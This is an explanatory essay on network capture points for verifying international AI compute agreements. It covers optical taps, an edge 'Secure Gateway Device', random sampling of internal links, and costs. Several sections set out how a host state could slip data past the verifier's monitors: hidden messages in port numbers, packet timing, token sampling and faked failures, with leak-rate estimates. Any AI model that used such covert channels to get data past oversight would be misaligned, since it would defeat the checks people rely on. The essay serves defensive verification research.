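# Capture points and tapping technology for high-speed AI cluster networks

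## Links, traffic and capture points in an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators and the networks that connect them. Accelerators are chips, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI models. The biggest models need more memory and arithmetic than a single chip can provide, so operators spread the work over thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout the job. If states agreed to limit how they use such clusters, each would want evidence of what the others' clusters had done, and network traffic could provide some of it.

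In this kind of arrangement, the host state, which many papers call the "prover", is the state whose data centres are open to monitoring, together with the operators under its authority. The verifier is the foreign state or international body that checks the host state's declarations. The verifier worries that the host state is hiding workloads, and the host state worries about losing its models and data to the inspectors.

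*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is network taps. The others include security features inside the chips, power meters, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. The paper focuses on large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. In known data centres, the verifier checks whether the declared work was what the host state said it was and whether the machines did any undeclared work. Taps cannot help with data centres that the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously stress-tested. They consider it an open research problem to prove from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed workload.

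Traffic is evidence because a cluster can do little useful work without it. Instructions, data and prompts have to come in, answers and finished models have to go out, and a calculation spread over many servers has to cross the links between them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) describes a procedure that uses this evidence. The host state first declares what code, data and models it runs. Devices on the network links then timestamp the passing traffic and compute a hash of its contents, a short number that changes if even one bit of the data does. The verifier receives a log of the packet headers and hashes, while the host state keeps the data itself. The verifier later picks entries from the log, and the host state must produce data that gives the same hashes and fits its declaration. The hash serves as a commitment, which fixes what passed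 over the link without revealing it. The procedure is still a proposal, and nacicankaya regards a working prototype as the most convincing evidence anyone could now add.

No agreement requires such taps today. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the latest US-Chinese understanding, reached at the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, is that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, but there was no public account of how either government would monitor compliance.

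### The four networks

Edge traffic, which network engineers call "north-south", passes between the data centre and the outside world and has to leave through a small number of fibres at the wall of the building. Internal, or "east-west", traffic passes between machines inside the data centre. Between two neighbouring servers, it may go through only one switch, so a tap higher in the network would miss it.

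The labels vary between vendors. Cisco, in a design for NVIDIA's GB300 racks, and Dell, in a storage design for NVIDIA's SuperPOD clusters, both call the storage network north-south, but nacicankaya counts it as east-west. Treating storage as internal makes more sense for a verifier, because a file can travel from disk to accelerator without crossing the cluster's edge.

Management and user traffic runs over ordinary Ethernet. This network carries users' prompts and the model's answers, commands from the scheduler that assigns jobs to servers, and administrators' logins. An inspector can learn a lot from relatively little traffic here, because a job's instructions and results both cross this network in fairly readable form.

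The storage network connects servers to file systems. Servers read training data and model weights over it and write checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved periodically during training. A record of this traffic would show which datasets and models a cluster had loaded, and when.

Servers or racks use the scale-out network to exchange numbers from a shared computation. During training, these are largely gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that each group of chips calculates from its share of the data and then combines with those from the other groups. When a cluster answers users, the traffic may include activations (the model's intermediate results) and the key-value cache (stored calculations about the text so far). These numbers are meaningless to a person reading them, but they interest a verifier because they are nearly unique to the computation that produced them.

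The scale-up network joins accelerators within a server, rack or pod so tightly that they can work almost as one processor. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs each. NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up technology, connects all 72 GPUs in one domain. Each tray also has four 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards for the scale-out network, one per GPU, and two 200 Gb/s connections for management and storage.

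NVIDIA also counted four networks in a 2019 cluster, but it left out NVLink and split management into an in-band network for normal operation and an out-of-band network that reaches a small controller on each server even when the server has crashed. For its GB200 clusters, NVIDIA (2025) lists an NVLink fabric, a compute fabric, and a shared fabric for storage and in-band Ethernet. Shared switches make inspection harder because an inspector can't tell what a cable is for from its position, as they could if each network had its own cables, and must rely on packet headers, which the host state's machines write. nacicankaya favours physical separation for this reason, and wants at least one tap on every path the verifier cares about.

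### Copper, multimode and single-mode fibre

How hard a link is to tap depends largely on its material. Copper is cheap and works inside a rack, up to about three to five metres at these speeds. As nacicankaya explains, no unpowered device can split off a usable copy of the signal from copper, so a copper tap has to receive the signal, digitise it and send it on.

Optical fibre comes in two types. Multimode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide, and light takes many paths through it. It works with inexpensive lasers, but the paths differ in travel time, which spreads out each pulse, so one 400 Gb/s multimode standard reaches only 100 metres. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, and light takes only one path through it. Its lasers cost more, but 400G-DR4, a common short-range single-mode standard, reaches 500 metres.

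NVLink within a rack runs on copper. For scale-out, nacicankaya finds that multimode is common on the shorter links inside a unit, single-mode is typical between units, and the industry is moving towards single-mode everywhere. Cisco already specifies single-mode for the 800 Gb/s cards in its GB300 design. Storage links use both types of fibre. NVIDIA's own racks use BlueField cards for storage and management, and the parts list for Cisco's design pairs one BlueField model with 400 Gb/s single-mode optics and another with 200 Gb/s multimode. The list also includes plain copper network cable at 1 and 10 Gb/s, speeds typical of out-of-band management.

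### Lanes and PAM4

A 400 or 800 Gb/s link is a bundle of slower channels called lanes. NVIDIA's data sheet *MMS4X00-NM-T 800G Twin-port OSFP to 2x400G Single Mode 500m* describes a transceiver, a plug-in module that converts a switch's electrical signals to light and back. This transceiver carries two independent 400 Gb/s links on one 800 Gb/s switch port. Each link has four lanes in each direction, and each lane has its own fibre. Each link's connector holds twelve fibres but uses only eight, so the full 800 Gb/s port needs sixteen.

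Every lane sends 53.125 billion symbols a second. With PAM4 (pulse amplitude modulation with four levels), each symbol is one of four brightness levels and carries two bits, compared with one bit in older two-level signalling. That makes 106.25 Gb/s per lane and 425 Gb/s over four lanes; the 25 Gb/s above the nominal 400 Gb/s is used for encoding and error correction. Within the same brightness range, neighbouring PAM4 levels are a third as far apart as the levels in two-level signalling, so a receiver starts to confuse them after a smaller loss of light. The loss a link can tolerate before its receiver fails is its link budget, and the link's total loss, including any added by a tap, must stay within it.

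Multiple lanes also make a link more work to copy. The transmitter spreads its data across the four lanes in small pieces, so one fibre carries only scattered fragments of every packet. A full copy of a 400 Gb/s link in both directions takes eight splitters, plus receivers that put the lanes back together. nacicankaya lists this striping across fibres among the unresolved problems of optical tapping. The number of fibres depends on the optics. The 100-metre multimode standard uses eight lanes of 50 Gb/s each way, so it needs sixteen fibres for the same 400 Gb/s.

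### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Operators can build a scale-out network with InfiniBand or Ethernet. Dell describes a standard block of 32 servers with InfiniBand, and Supermicro describes the same block with NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet. In either case the servers need remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes data straight into another server's memory without occupying that server's processor.

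InfiniBand was designed around RDMA. A port transmits only when the port at the other end has signalled free buffer space, so congestion rarely causes packet loss. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns addresses and sets the routes. Ethernet is the general-purpose technology of offices and the internet. Its switches normally discard packets when their buffers fill, and RDMA handles lost packets badly. The common way to run RDMA on Ethernet is RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which puts InfiniBand's transport messages inside ordinary internet packets. Operators usually configure the switches to pause senders, or to mark packets as a warning, before the buffers overflow.

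The choice between InfiniBand and Ethernet affects the equipment behind a glass splitter, but not the splitter itself. NVIDIA offers its twin-port module for both InfiniBand and Ethernet switches, with the same wavelength, lanes and signalling. An Ethernet recorder can read the outer headers of a RoCE packet as it would those of any other Ethernet packet, but InfiniBand packets have their own format and need a decoder made for it.

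### Capture points

A capture point is any place where equipment copies, measures or summarises network traffic for the verifier.

A passive optical tap is an unpowered glass splitter that sends a fixed share of a fibre's light, often 5 or 10 per cent, to a second fibre, called the monitor leg. The rest of the light continues along the production link on the live leg. The tap has no software and no network address.

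An active tap sits in the link, receives the signal and sends it on. An active warden is an active tap that also re-times the traffic and rewrites free header fields so that they cannot carry hidden messages. The added delay matters little at the edge but a lot between accelerators.

In port mirroring, the switch copies packets from chosen ports to another port. A variant, ERSPAN, wraps the copies in new packets and sends them to a remote address.

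Packet brokers gather the output of many taps or mirror ports, filter and trim it, and distribute it to recorders, but they produce no evidence of their own.

A network card keeps running totals of bytes, packets and errors in hardware counters, which software on the server reads. These counters measure the volume of traffic but don't record its content.

In-band telemetry consists of measurements that switches write into passing packets or generate from them, such as a packet's route or the length of the queue it waited in. It describes how traffic moved but not what the payload contains.

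| Capture point | What it yields | Who controls it | Power and configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive optical tap | Every bit on the fibre | The verifier, in nacicankaya's proposal | Splitter needs neither; receivers need both |
| Active tap | Every bit, with the option to alter timing and headers | The verifier, under the host state's scrutiny | Both |
| Port mirroring | Copies of packets from selected ports | The switch's administrator, so the host state | Both |
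| Packet broker | A filtered selection of what taps and mirrors supply | Whichever side installs it | Both |
| Network-card counters | Totals of bytes, packets and errors | The host state, which runs the server | Power from the server; software to read them |
| In-band telemetry | Routes, delays and queue lengths | The host state, which runs the switches | Both, on switches that support it |

The column on control matters as much as the one on content, because mirrored packets, counters and telemetry all come from machines that the host state administers. The verifier has to trust this data or find an independent way to check it. The verifier doesn't have to trust software when it uses a splitter, but somebody still has to make sure that the splitter is on the right fibre. Control can also be divided. nacicankaya suggests that the host state put its own passive taps on the output of the verifier's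 devices, so that it can inspect every bit that leaves.

### A unit of 256 accelerators

Clusters grow by adding copies of a standard block, which vendors call a scalable unit. Each unit has 32 servers with eight accelerators each, or 256 accelerators in total. glennklockwood gives this size for NVIDIA's B200 servers, and nacicankaya bases calculations on a Supermicro version with H100 or H200 chips. The unit is a convenient running example because vendors sell it and the arithmetic is manageable. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs contains about 780 of them.

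nacicankaya assumes that half of the unit's top-level switches serve traffic to other units, and counts 256 links of 400 Gb/s to tap, as many as there are accelerators. With both directions included they can carry 204.8 Tb/s. On optics with eight active fibres per link, that means 2,048 fibres to split. Which links these are in a real building depends on how the operator has arranged the switches, for instance as a fat tree or in a rail-optimised layout.

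One direction of one such link delivers 50 gigabytes a second at full rate. Over a day that is 4.3 petabytes, or 216 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. All 256 links in both directions carry up to 25.6 terabytes a second, or about 2.2 exabytes a day, which would fill some 110,000 drives. These figures are calculated maximums. The volume to store depends on actual use, because links are idle between bursts and a recorder can discard the filler signal they send when they have no packets. Even at a tenth of the maximum, one unit would fill about 11,000 drives a day.

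Storage traffic is far lighter. Under the guidelines that glennklockwood reproduces, a B200 unit of the same size should be able to read 40 gigabytes a second from storage at the standard level and 125 at the enhanced level. The enhanced figure equals 1 Tb/s, about 0.5% of the scale-out links' 204.8 Tb/s capacity, although this compares a performance target with a physical maximum. nacicankaya therefore thinks that hashing all storage traffic is plausible but storing all scale-out traffic is infeasible.

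## The case for recording everything at the building's edge

If a few fibres at the building's edge are the only way in or out of a data centre, every job's instructions and results must cross them. A verifier who records everything there has evidence of each job without tapping the thousands of links inside. nacicankaya argues that a perfect record of edge traffic would, in theory, make every other tap unnecessary.

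*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a design for a "Secure Gateway Device". The lead author, Naci Cankaya, also writes the nacicankaya blog, so the traffic estimates and the device design do not come from independent sources. The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed. It cannot stop a cluster from doing such work, so the argument assumes that a hidden computation is worth little to the host state while its results remain inside.

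Edge traffic is also well suited to inspection because it is readable and tolerates some delay. nacicankaya expects edge taps to become more important as more of the internal traffic stays within racks wired with copper, where optical splitters don't work.

### How much traffic there is

nacicankaya's estimate takes the unit of 32 servers and 256 accelerators and supposes that it does nothing but answer users at full speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published throughput figures for its own servers. Some of them read users' prompts, and others decode, which means that they write the answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In DeepSeek's proportions, 6 of the 32 servers would read and 26 would decode. At 14,800 tokens a second each, the 26 decoding servers produce about 385,000 tokens a second.

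A token is only about four characters of English, but OpenAI's streaming format sends each one in its own message, along with labels such as the model's name and the time. The message for the word "Hello" is 228 characters long, which nacicankaya rounds up to 250 bytes. At that size, 385,000 tokens a second come to 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 Gb/s. Prompts add less than 2 megabytes a second because each one is sent whole, with a single set of labels.

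For a site with 200,000 accelerators, the same arithmetic gives about 600 Gb/s, which two 400 Gb/s links could carry. The scale-out links of a single unit have a capacity of 204.8 Tb/s, about 340 times the estimated edge traffic of the whole site.

To estimate the cost of the taps, nacicankaya assumes that the real traffic is 100 times higher, or 60 Tb/s, which takes about 150 links of 400 Gb/s. Each link needs two transceivers at $450 apiece and one $5,000 FPGA (field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture). The parts for all 150 links total $885,000. That is about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with 200,000 accelerators that cost about $9.3 billion according to the research group Epoch AI. The estimate excludes the guards, cameras and sealed conduits that would keep anyone from running a cable around the taps, and it covers only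 one set of processors, although the design needs some duplication. Even if the taps cost ten times as much, they would come to about 0.1% of the cost of the site.

These figures are all calculated, because nacicankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. nacicankaya describes the 600 Gb/s as a minimum for a site answering users at maximum capacity. Administrators' sessions, file transfers and cloud customers' traffic add to that. Image generation could also raise the figure. In nacicankaya's tests on H100 chips, a fast image model put out about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, though the packaging around text offsets much of that difference. A training run split between two buildings would also send gradients across the edge.

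The taps could handle a hundredfold error in the traffic estimate, but the host state's storage for the original data might not. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of answers from 100,000 accelerators would fill 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million. At 60 Tb/s and the same drive prices, storage for a 200,000-accelerator site would cost more than €4 billion a year, almost half of what Colossus 1 cost. Cankaya and colleagues expect large savings from compression and from not storing the packaging around every token, and the host state wouldn't need a second copy of a file it already keeps. The size of these savings depends on what the traffic consists of, which nobody outside the operators seems to know.

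### A packet's path through the gateway

The hashes commit the host state to the contents of its traffic, but they don't cover everything that could carry a message. Steganography, or hiding a message inside ordinary data, can use packet header fields whose exact values hardly matter. The timing of packets and properties of the light, such as its phase or polarisation, can also carry a message. The Secure Gateway Device therefore combines a hashing tap with an active warden.

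A packet carrying part of a model's answer to a user leaves the server, crosses the internal network and reaches the device just before the gateway that encrypts traffic for the outside world. Its contents are still readable at that point. Cankaya and colleagues assume that traffic beyond the gateway is encrypted, whereas nacicankaya thinks it is often readable at the wall of the building, because providers tend to remove customers' encryption at separate sites closer to the users. The design can handle both cases. If encrypted packets reach the device, it hashes them as they are, and the host state saves the keys so that it can decrypt them for a later check.

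The warden starts with the headers. When a data centre opens a connection, it picks a port number, typically from a range of about 28,000. Any of them will work, so the choice can carry almost 15 bits to an accomplice outside. A customer can send messages in by the same method. Choosing between just two port numbers sends one bit per request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second. The warden replaces the port number with its own and keeps a table so that replies reach the right connection. It also replaces the starting number from which TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, counts the bytes of a connection, and shifts the count in every later packet by the same amount. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. Padding is simpler because the warden can set it to zero.

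Ports and starting numbers can't all be zero, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. The warden needs random values, but whoever supplied them could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol, in which the host state and the verifier each have a device that generates random numbers. Both devices commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the warden combines the two bit by bit. Neither side can control the result, which is random as long as at least one side is honest. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for a coin flip, and the warden uses them strictly in order.

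The warden then re-times the traffic by holding packets in a buffer and sending them out on a fixed schedule with its own laser, which removes anything hidden in the light or in the gaps between packets. The host state can still convey information by varying how many packets it sends. On a 100 Gb/s link with a 10-millisecond buffer, up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes fit into each window, so the count can convey about 19 bits per window. The order of the packets could convey far more, since the host state controls all the connections and can interleave them as it likes. Cankaya and colleagues want the warden to send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in a prescribed order. The host state could then signal only by choosing when to open or close a connection. The buffering delay is acceptable because models already take 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token.

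A separate processor hashes the payloads in groups of an agreed size and sends the hashes to the verifier over a dedicated fibre. It leaves out the headers, so the host state doesn't have to store the header values the warden made up.

The host state has its own passive splitter on this fibre, so it can compute the hashes itself from the original payloads and check that the line carries nothing else. The verifier's processor might still leak secrets through the timing of the hashes, so they pass through a re-timing stage that the host state controls. Another splitter after that stage lets the verifier's processor check that the hashes came through unaltered. The design in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also removes timestamps from the device's output, because their last digits could hide information. Each side instead records when the hashes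 arrive.

### Why no chip needs the trust of both sides

Nobody knows how to prove that a chip is free of backdoors, which is the main obstacle to the obvious alternative, a single tamper-proof chip that both governments trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing only the doping, the impurities that give a transistor its electrical properties. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

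In the gateway design, only one side needs to trust each processor, because the other side can watch its inputs and outputs. If the verifier's chip hid a secret in its hashes, the host state would find a mismatch when it recomputed them. Both sides can check the warden, since they know which random numbers it should have used and can look for them in the outgoing packets. The host state may also worry that a device on its only link to the outside could edit its traffic, so nacicankaya proposes that the host state put passive taps before and after the device.

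Both sides do have to trust the optics. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one without notice and take it to a laboratory.

This seems to me the most convincing part of the design, but it needs a procedure for the day when the checks disagree.

A mismatch might be an attempt to cheat or an accidentally flipped bit. The alarm also needs a channel that neither side can block or misuse, which Cankaya lists as an open question. Each deliberate device failure can leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

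### What still leaks through the answers

The warden can rewrite headers, but rewriting a model's answers would change what the customer gets. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden messages in these answers as their biggest remaining problem by several orders of magnitude.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses a random number to pick one. An operator who can choose freely among plausible tokens can hide a secret message in normal-looking text. The verifier can prevent most of this by fixing the random numbers in advance and rerunning a sample of the answers to check that the tokens match. But computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. If the rerun adds in a different order, it can pick a different token when two are nearly tied. The verifier has to tolerate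 such differences, and the host state can hide messages within that tolerance.

Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at about 0.1 bit per token, based on a 2025 experiment in which Rinberg and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token could carry at most about 17 bits, and less than 0.5% of that got past the checks. In the worst case, with every accelerator busy and every answer under the cheater's control, a full site of 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 Mbit/s. That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

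The same rate, 0.1 bit per token, would also support a modest hidden service. nacicankaya assumes that a smuggler needs 16 to 32 bits to send one token without packaging. For every 100 tokens of declared answers, the smuggler could then send about 0.3 to 0.6 hidden tokens. At a site of this size, that is the output of roughly 600 to 1,250 accelerators. Whether that matters depends on what an agreement is supposed to prevent.

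Other leaks are much smaller. The host state could fake hardware failures and use the point at which an answer breaks off as a signal. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, a site with 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 failures a day, which together could carry roughly 1 kilobit. Diagnostic data such as chip temperatures could also carry hidden messages, and Cankaya and colleagues would rely on the rules of an agreement to limit how much of this data may leave the site.

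Hidden instructions can still enter, because users can write anything in a prompt or attach any image. The device records these instructions without detecting them, so the design depends much more on controlling outgoing data than on interpreting incoming data.

### Exact replay

The proposed fix for the leak in the answers is to make the rerun exact. If the verifier can reproduce every token bit for bit, it doesn't need to tolerate any mismatch, so the host state can't use mismatches to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, and by Cankaya showing that models already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stay the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek released software for a large production model whose results don't depend on the batch, reportedly with little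 loss of speed.

The host state would have to record the conditions of each computation, including the chip type, the exact model weights, the software versions and how it divided the model among chips. Cankaya says that only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, and that it can be logged as a single number. The verifier could then rerun the work on the same type of chip, or imitate that chip's rounding in software on a different one.

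Cankaya has demonstrated the software route on Qwen3 4B, a small model, using an emulator he describes as an unoptimised proof of concept. This gives the principle some experimental support, but it has yet to be extended to the mixed workload of a large commercial site. The emulator's speed matters less because the verifier reruns only a random sample. As a fallback, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden add just enough noise to the model's probabilities to mask the rounding differences. The warden would then have to take part in choosing every token, which would make it more complicated.

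### What exists so far

The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored fibres. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring needed to ensure this to others.

They have tested the device only in a Python simulation, not in hardware. The simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gb/s link. Most of the individual parts are better supported. In 2020 Xing, Kang and Chen built an active warden from a programmable network switch, which Cankaya and colleagues cite as evidence that wardens can handle 100 Gb/s. For hashing, nacicankaya calculates from published FPGA results that twelve parallel circuits could process about 410 Gb/s on roughly 13% of a mid-range chip. No one has shown these parts working together with two hostile parties checking each other.

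Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration with one monitored server, one gateway and one verification server in a few months. The engineering firm Amodo Design is working on part of the problem. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an approach that puts a hashing device behind a tap, and compares hashing whole packets with hashing only their payloads. In mid-2026 Cankaya wrote that nobody had yet built an active warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA, a design he considers more suitable for a treaty than a reprogrammed switch. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of a complete gateway.

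## The case for tapping links between servers

A record of edge traffic shows what entered and left a data centre, but the verifier has to infer what the machines did in between. Baker and colleagues point out that a host state could exploit this gap by encoding a forbidden model's weights in harmless-looking output, or by generating training data inside the cluster so that it never arrives from outside. They see this as a reason to also collect evidence of the cluster's internal activity.

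The argument for edge taps also assumes that hidden work is of little use while its results stay in the building. That assumption is weakest for training, because a state could train a forbidden model over several months and keep it on the cluster's disks until it withdrew from the agreement. Throughout the run, its servers would have to exchange gradients over the scale-out network and save checkpoints over the storage network, so taps on those links would collect direct traces of the computation.

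nacicankaya treats internal taps as a second line of defence behind the edge. Storage taps can expose the loading of an undeclared model, but not extra work on a declared one. Scale-out taps can expose a large training run, because the gradients have to cross them. Neither helps much against secret use of a declared model inside a single copper-wired rack.

### Random samples from every server

Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol that starts with a tamper-evident tap on every accelerator or, in a less demanding version, on every server. Both sides would vet the taps, since the verifier could hide a spying function in them and the host state could interfere with them. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design. The host state would scan the taps, take apart a random sample and physically limit how much data the taps can send. The verifier would seal the taps in enclosures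 that reveal tampering and inspect some of the enclosures at random.

The taps then log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the chips, including kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU which calculations to do. The samples are of little use if data can travel by another route, so the verifier also needs physical inspections, cameras and barriers to rule out large side channels.

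The verifier does the checking on chips that both sides have secured. It reruns some of the kernels to confirm that the host state correctly describes what their instructions mean, then compares the kernels and the other logged data with the declared code. To make this comparison, it could derive from the code what the taps should have recorded, or reconstruct the code from the recordings. The comparison is the proposal's central open research problem, and better tap hardware will not solve it.

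Baker and colleagues suggest that the host state could send the taps specially formatted information during a job, to give the verifier something definite to check. They also suggest that the verifier could fill most of a cluster's memory with known data, such as random numbers, and ask for it back. If the cluster can return the data, it had little room for anything else at that moment.

A tap on each chip would reveal the most, but it would have to copy the traffic between the chip and its memory, or between chips over NVLink. Those connections carry terabytes a second. Manufacturers package the memory together with the chip, and NVLink is proprietary, so tapping either would require redesigning or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, follow more open specifications and use equipment that is easier to replace.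 Even at that speed, one tap recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the protocol relies on samples.

Taps on the links between servers don't capture traffic between chips in the same server. Baker and colleagues therefore think these taps may serve better as a supplement to rerunning parts of the declared work than as an independent guarantee.

### Digital perimeters

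Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), place their checks even further out. They say that networking hardware could in theory log every exchange between devices in a data centre, but that this is impractical because AI chips exchange so much data. They instead propose "digital perimeters", boundaries that no data can cross without the verifier noticing. A perimeter can surround a rack, a pod of dozens to hundreds of chips, or the whole building.

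In the version based on network traffic, hardware at the boundary keeps a full log for the host state and sends the verifier a stream of commitments. Perimeters can be nested, so the host state would have to defeat at least two gateways to get data out of a pod and then out of the building unnoticed. Harack and colleagues also describe a perimeter based on encryption, in which the gateway encrypts outgoing data with one key from each side so that neither can read a copy alone.

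A tap at a pod's perimeter covers less of the traffic than the protocol of Baker and colleagues, but it records that part completely. It misses traffic inside the pod, but a training run spread over many pods has to send data across the perimeter constantly. Harack and colleagues warn that a verifier who inspects all the data at a boundary still won't know its full meaning, since it may contain hidden messages. They also leave open whether mutually trusted hardware would be fast enough. If it isn't, they suggest having two or three independently built devices compute the same commitments and raise an alarm when the results differ.

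Repairs are a practical difficulty because AI chips fail often, and an inspector might have to attend whenever a technician opened a sealed pod. Cankaya and colleagues build on both proposals, but their gateway at the edge leaves far less equipment to watch.

### One link in 256

nacicankaya's design for the scale-out network separates physical coverage from recording. Every link gets a passive splitter, so the host state has no untapped link to use. The monitor legs all lead to an optical switch, a device that connects one of many incoming fibres to its output without converting the light to an electrical signal. The switch opens one of the unit's 256 links at a time, at random, and an FPGA behind it timestamps and processes what arrives. Because the splitters only take light out, the verifier can't use them to slip corrupted data into the host state's training run.

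nacicankaya proposes to record 0.01% of the unit's 204.8 Tb/s scale-out capacity, or about 20 Gb/s. An open link can deliver 400 Gb/s in each direction, so the FPGA would record one direction for about 5% of the time. Averaged over the unit, each direction of each link would be on record for some nine seconds a day. At full load the recordings would fill 11 drives of 20 terabytes a day, compared with about 110,000 for everything.

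Nine seconds a day is of little use against a job that lasts a few minutes. A training run of several months gives the verifier many more chances, and the host state can't predict when the switch will open a given link. The odds of catching a particular violation depend on how long it lasts and how much of the network it uses.

This equipment would cost up to $25,000 per unit, nacicankaya estimates, or about 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price. The optical switch accounts for $10,000 to $15,000, extrapolated from the price of a smaller model with 64 inputs, and the FPGA accounts for $5,000. The rest covers splices and, where necessary, amplifying the weak light on the monitor leg.

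The estimate treats each link as a single fibre. That is enough to copy one direction of a duplex link, the type nacicankaya prefers for tapping, which uses one fibre each way. The common 400G-DR4 optics use four fibres in each direction, so a full copy of one direction would take four synchronised optical switches. At the same prices, the total would rise to between $55,000 and $70,000, or about 0.5 to 0.6% of the unit's price.

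nacicankaya's wider range for scale-out taps is 0.2 to 1.5% of the cost of the data centre, depending on how deep in the network they go. Deeper links are more likely to be multimode, which is a poor match for splitters. Replacing those optics in an existing cluster would add about 1%, compared with 0.1% if the buyer specified single-mode from the start. All these figures also assume that the production link can spare the light for a splitter.

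### What one tensor can show

The traffic on these links is mostly tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A gradient tensor depends on the model's weights at that step and on the batch of training examples the chips just processed. A slice of a key-value cache can depend on tens of thousands of tokens of text. Even one kilobyte holds 512 16-bit numbers, and a different model or different data would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. If the verifier reruns the declared step from a declared checkpoint and gets matching numbers, it has strong evidence that the chips did that step.

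A match between a sample and the declared work covers only the traffic that the tap sampled. The verifier gets evidence that there is no hidden work by taking many random samples and finding no unexplained tensors. A sample that fits none of the declared work would need an explanation.

The verifier needs labels to find the right step to rerun. nacicankaya would have the host state label each transfer with a job number, the type of tensor, the layer of the model, the position in the text and the training step. These labels are tiny compared with the tensors. Without them, the verifier would have to search through the enormous set of intermediate results from a rerun. The host state's machines write the labels, but a false label would send the verifier to a calculation whose results don't match the transferred data.

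Hashes are less useful on links between servers than at the edge, because a rerun with slightly different rounding won't match them and the host state can't keep all the original tensors. nacicankaya suggests having the taps keep the sampled tensors themselves, so the verifier can accept a close match, and calls the alternative, an exact rerun, more speculative for internal traffic.

Stored tensors are also more sensitive than hashes, because they could reveal something about the host state's models. The verifier would therefore have to examine them in a secure environment like the one in Cankaya's system overview, which outputs only results in a format both sides agreed on in advance.

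### Storage taps and their cost

Storage traffic doesn't have the same problem with hashes. A saved file has the same bits every time a server reads it, so the verifier can hash all the traffic while the host state keeps the files.

The unit has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s each, or 25.6 Tb/s in total, but they are rarely busy at the same time. Based on the documentation for DeepSeek's 3FS file system, nacicankaya assumes that traffic averages 6% of capacity. Processors that can handle twice that average, about 3 Tb/s per unit, should be enough if several units share them. This is three times the 1 Tb/s in the enhanced read guideline for a B200 unit of the same size. In return, the host state would have to avoid saturating all its storage links at once, and the taps could check this.

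nacicankaya gives two ranges for the cost of storage taps: 0.3 to 0.5% in the main text and 0.6 to 0.75% in an appendix. The parts list explains most of the difference.

| Parts for one $12 million unit | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Optical receivers for 64 links | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Subtotal | $35,000 (0.3%) | $60,000 (0.5%) |
| Single-mode optics for one stage of the network | $40,000 | $40,000 |
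| Total | $75,000 (0.6%) | $100,000 (0.8%) |

The subtotal matches the range in the main text. The appendix gives its higher range as the cost for a storage network that already has single-mode links, but the cost of the parts reaches 0.6% only if it includes new single-mode optics. With the cheaper receivers, the upper total is $90,000, or exactly 0.75%. The lower range therefore seems right for a cluster that already has suitable links, and the higher range for one that needs new optics.

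### Can manufacturers supply the parts?

A design that costs 0.2% as much as a unit may still be impossible to deploy if manufacturers can't make enough parts. nacicankaya estimates that the scale-out design would need 390,600 optical switches worldwide, and gives 15 million H100-equivalents as the basis. But at one switch for every 256 chips, 15 million would need only about 58,600 switches. The estimate matches 100 million H100-equivalents, the stock expected by 2027.

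According to industry figures that nacicankaya cites, manufacturers made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023 and may make more than 50,000 a year by 2029. At 50,000 a year, even the lower number of 390,600 switches would take almost eight years to make. Links that need four switches each would make the shortage worse.

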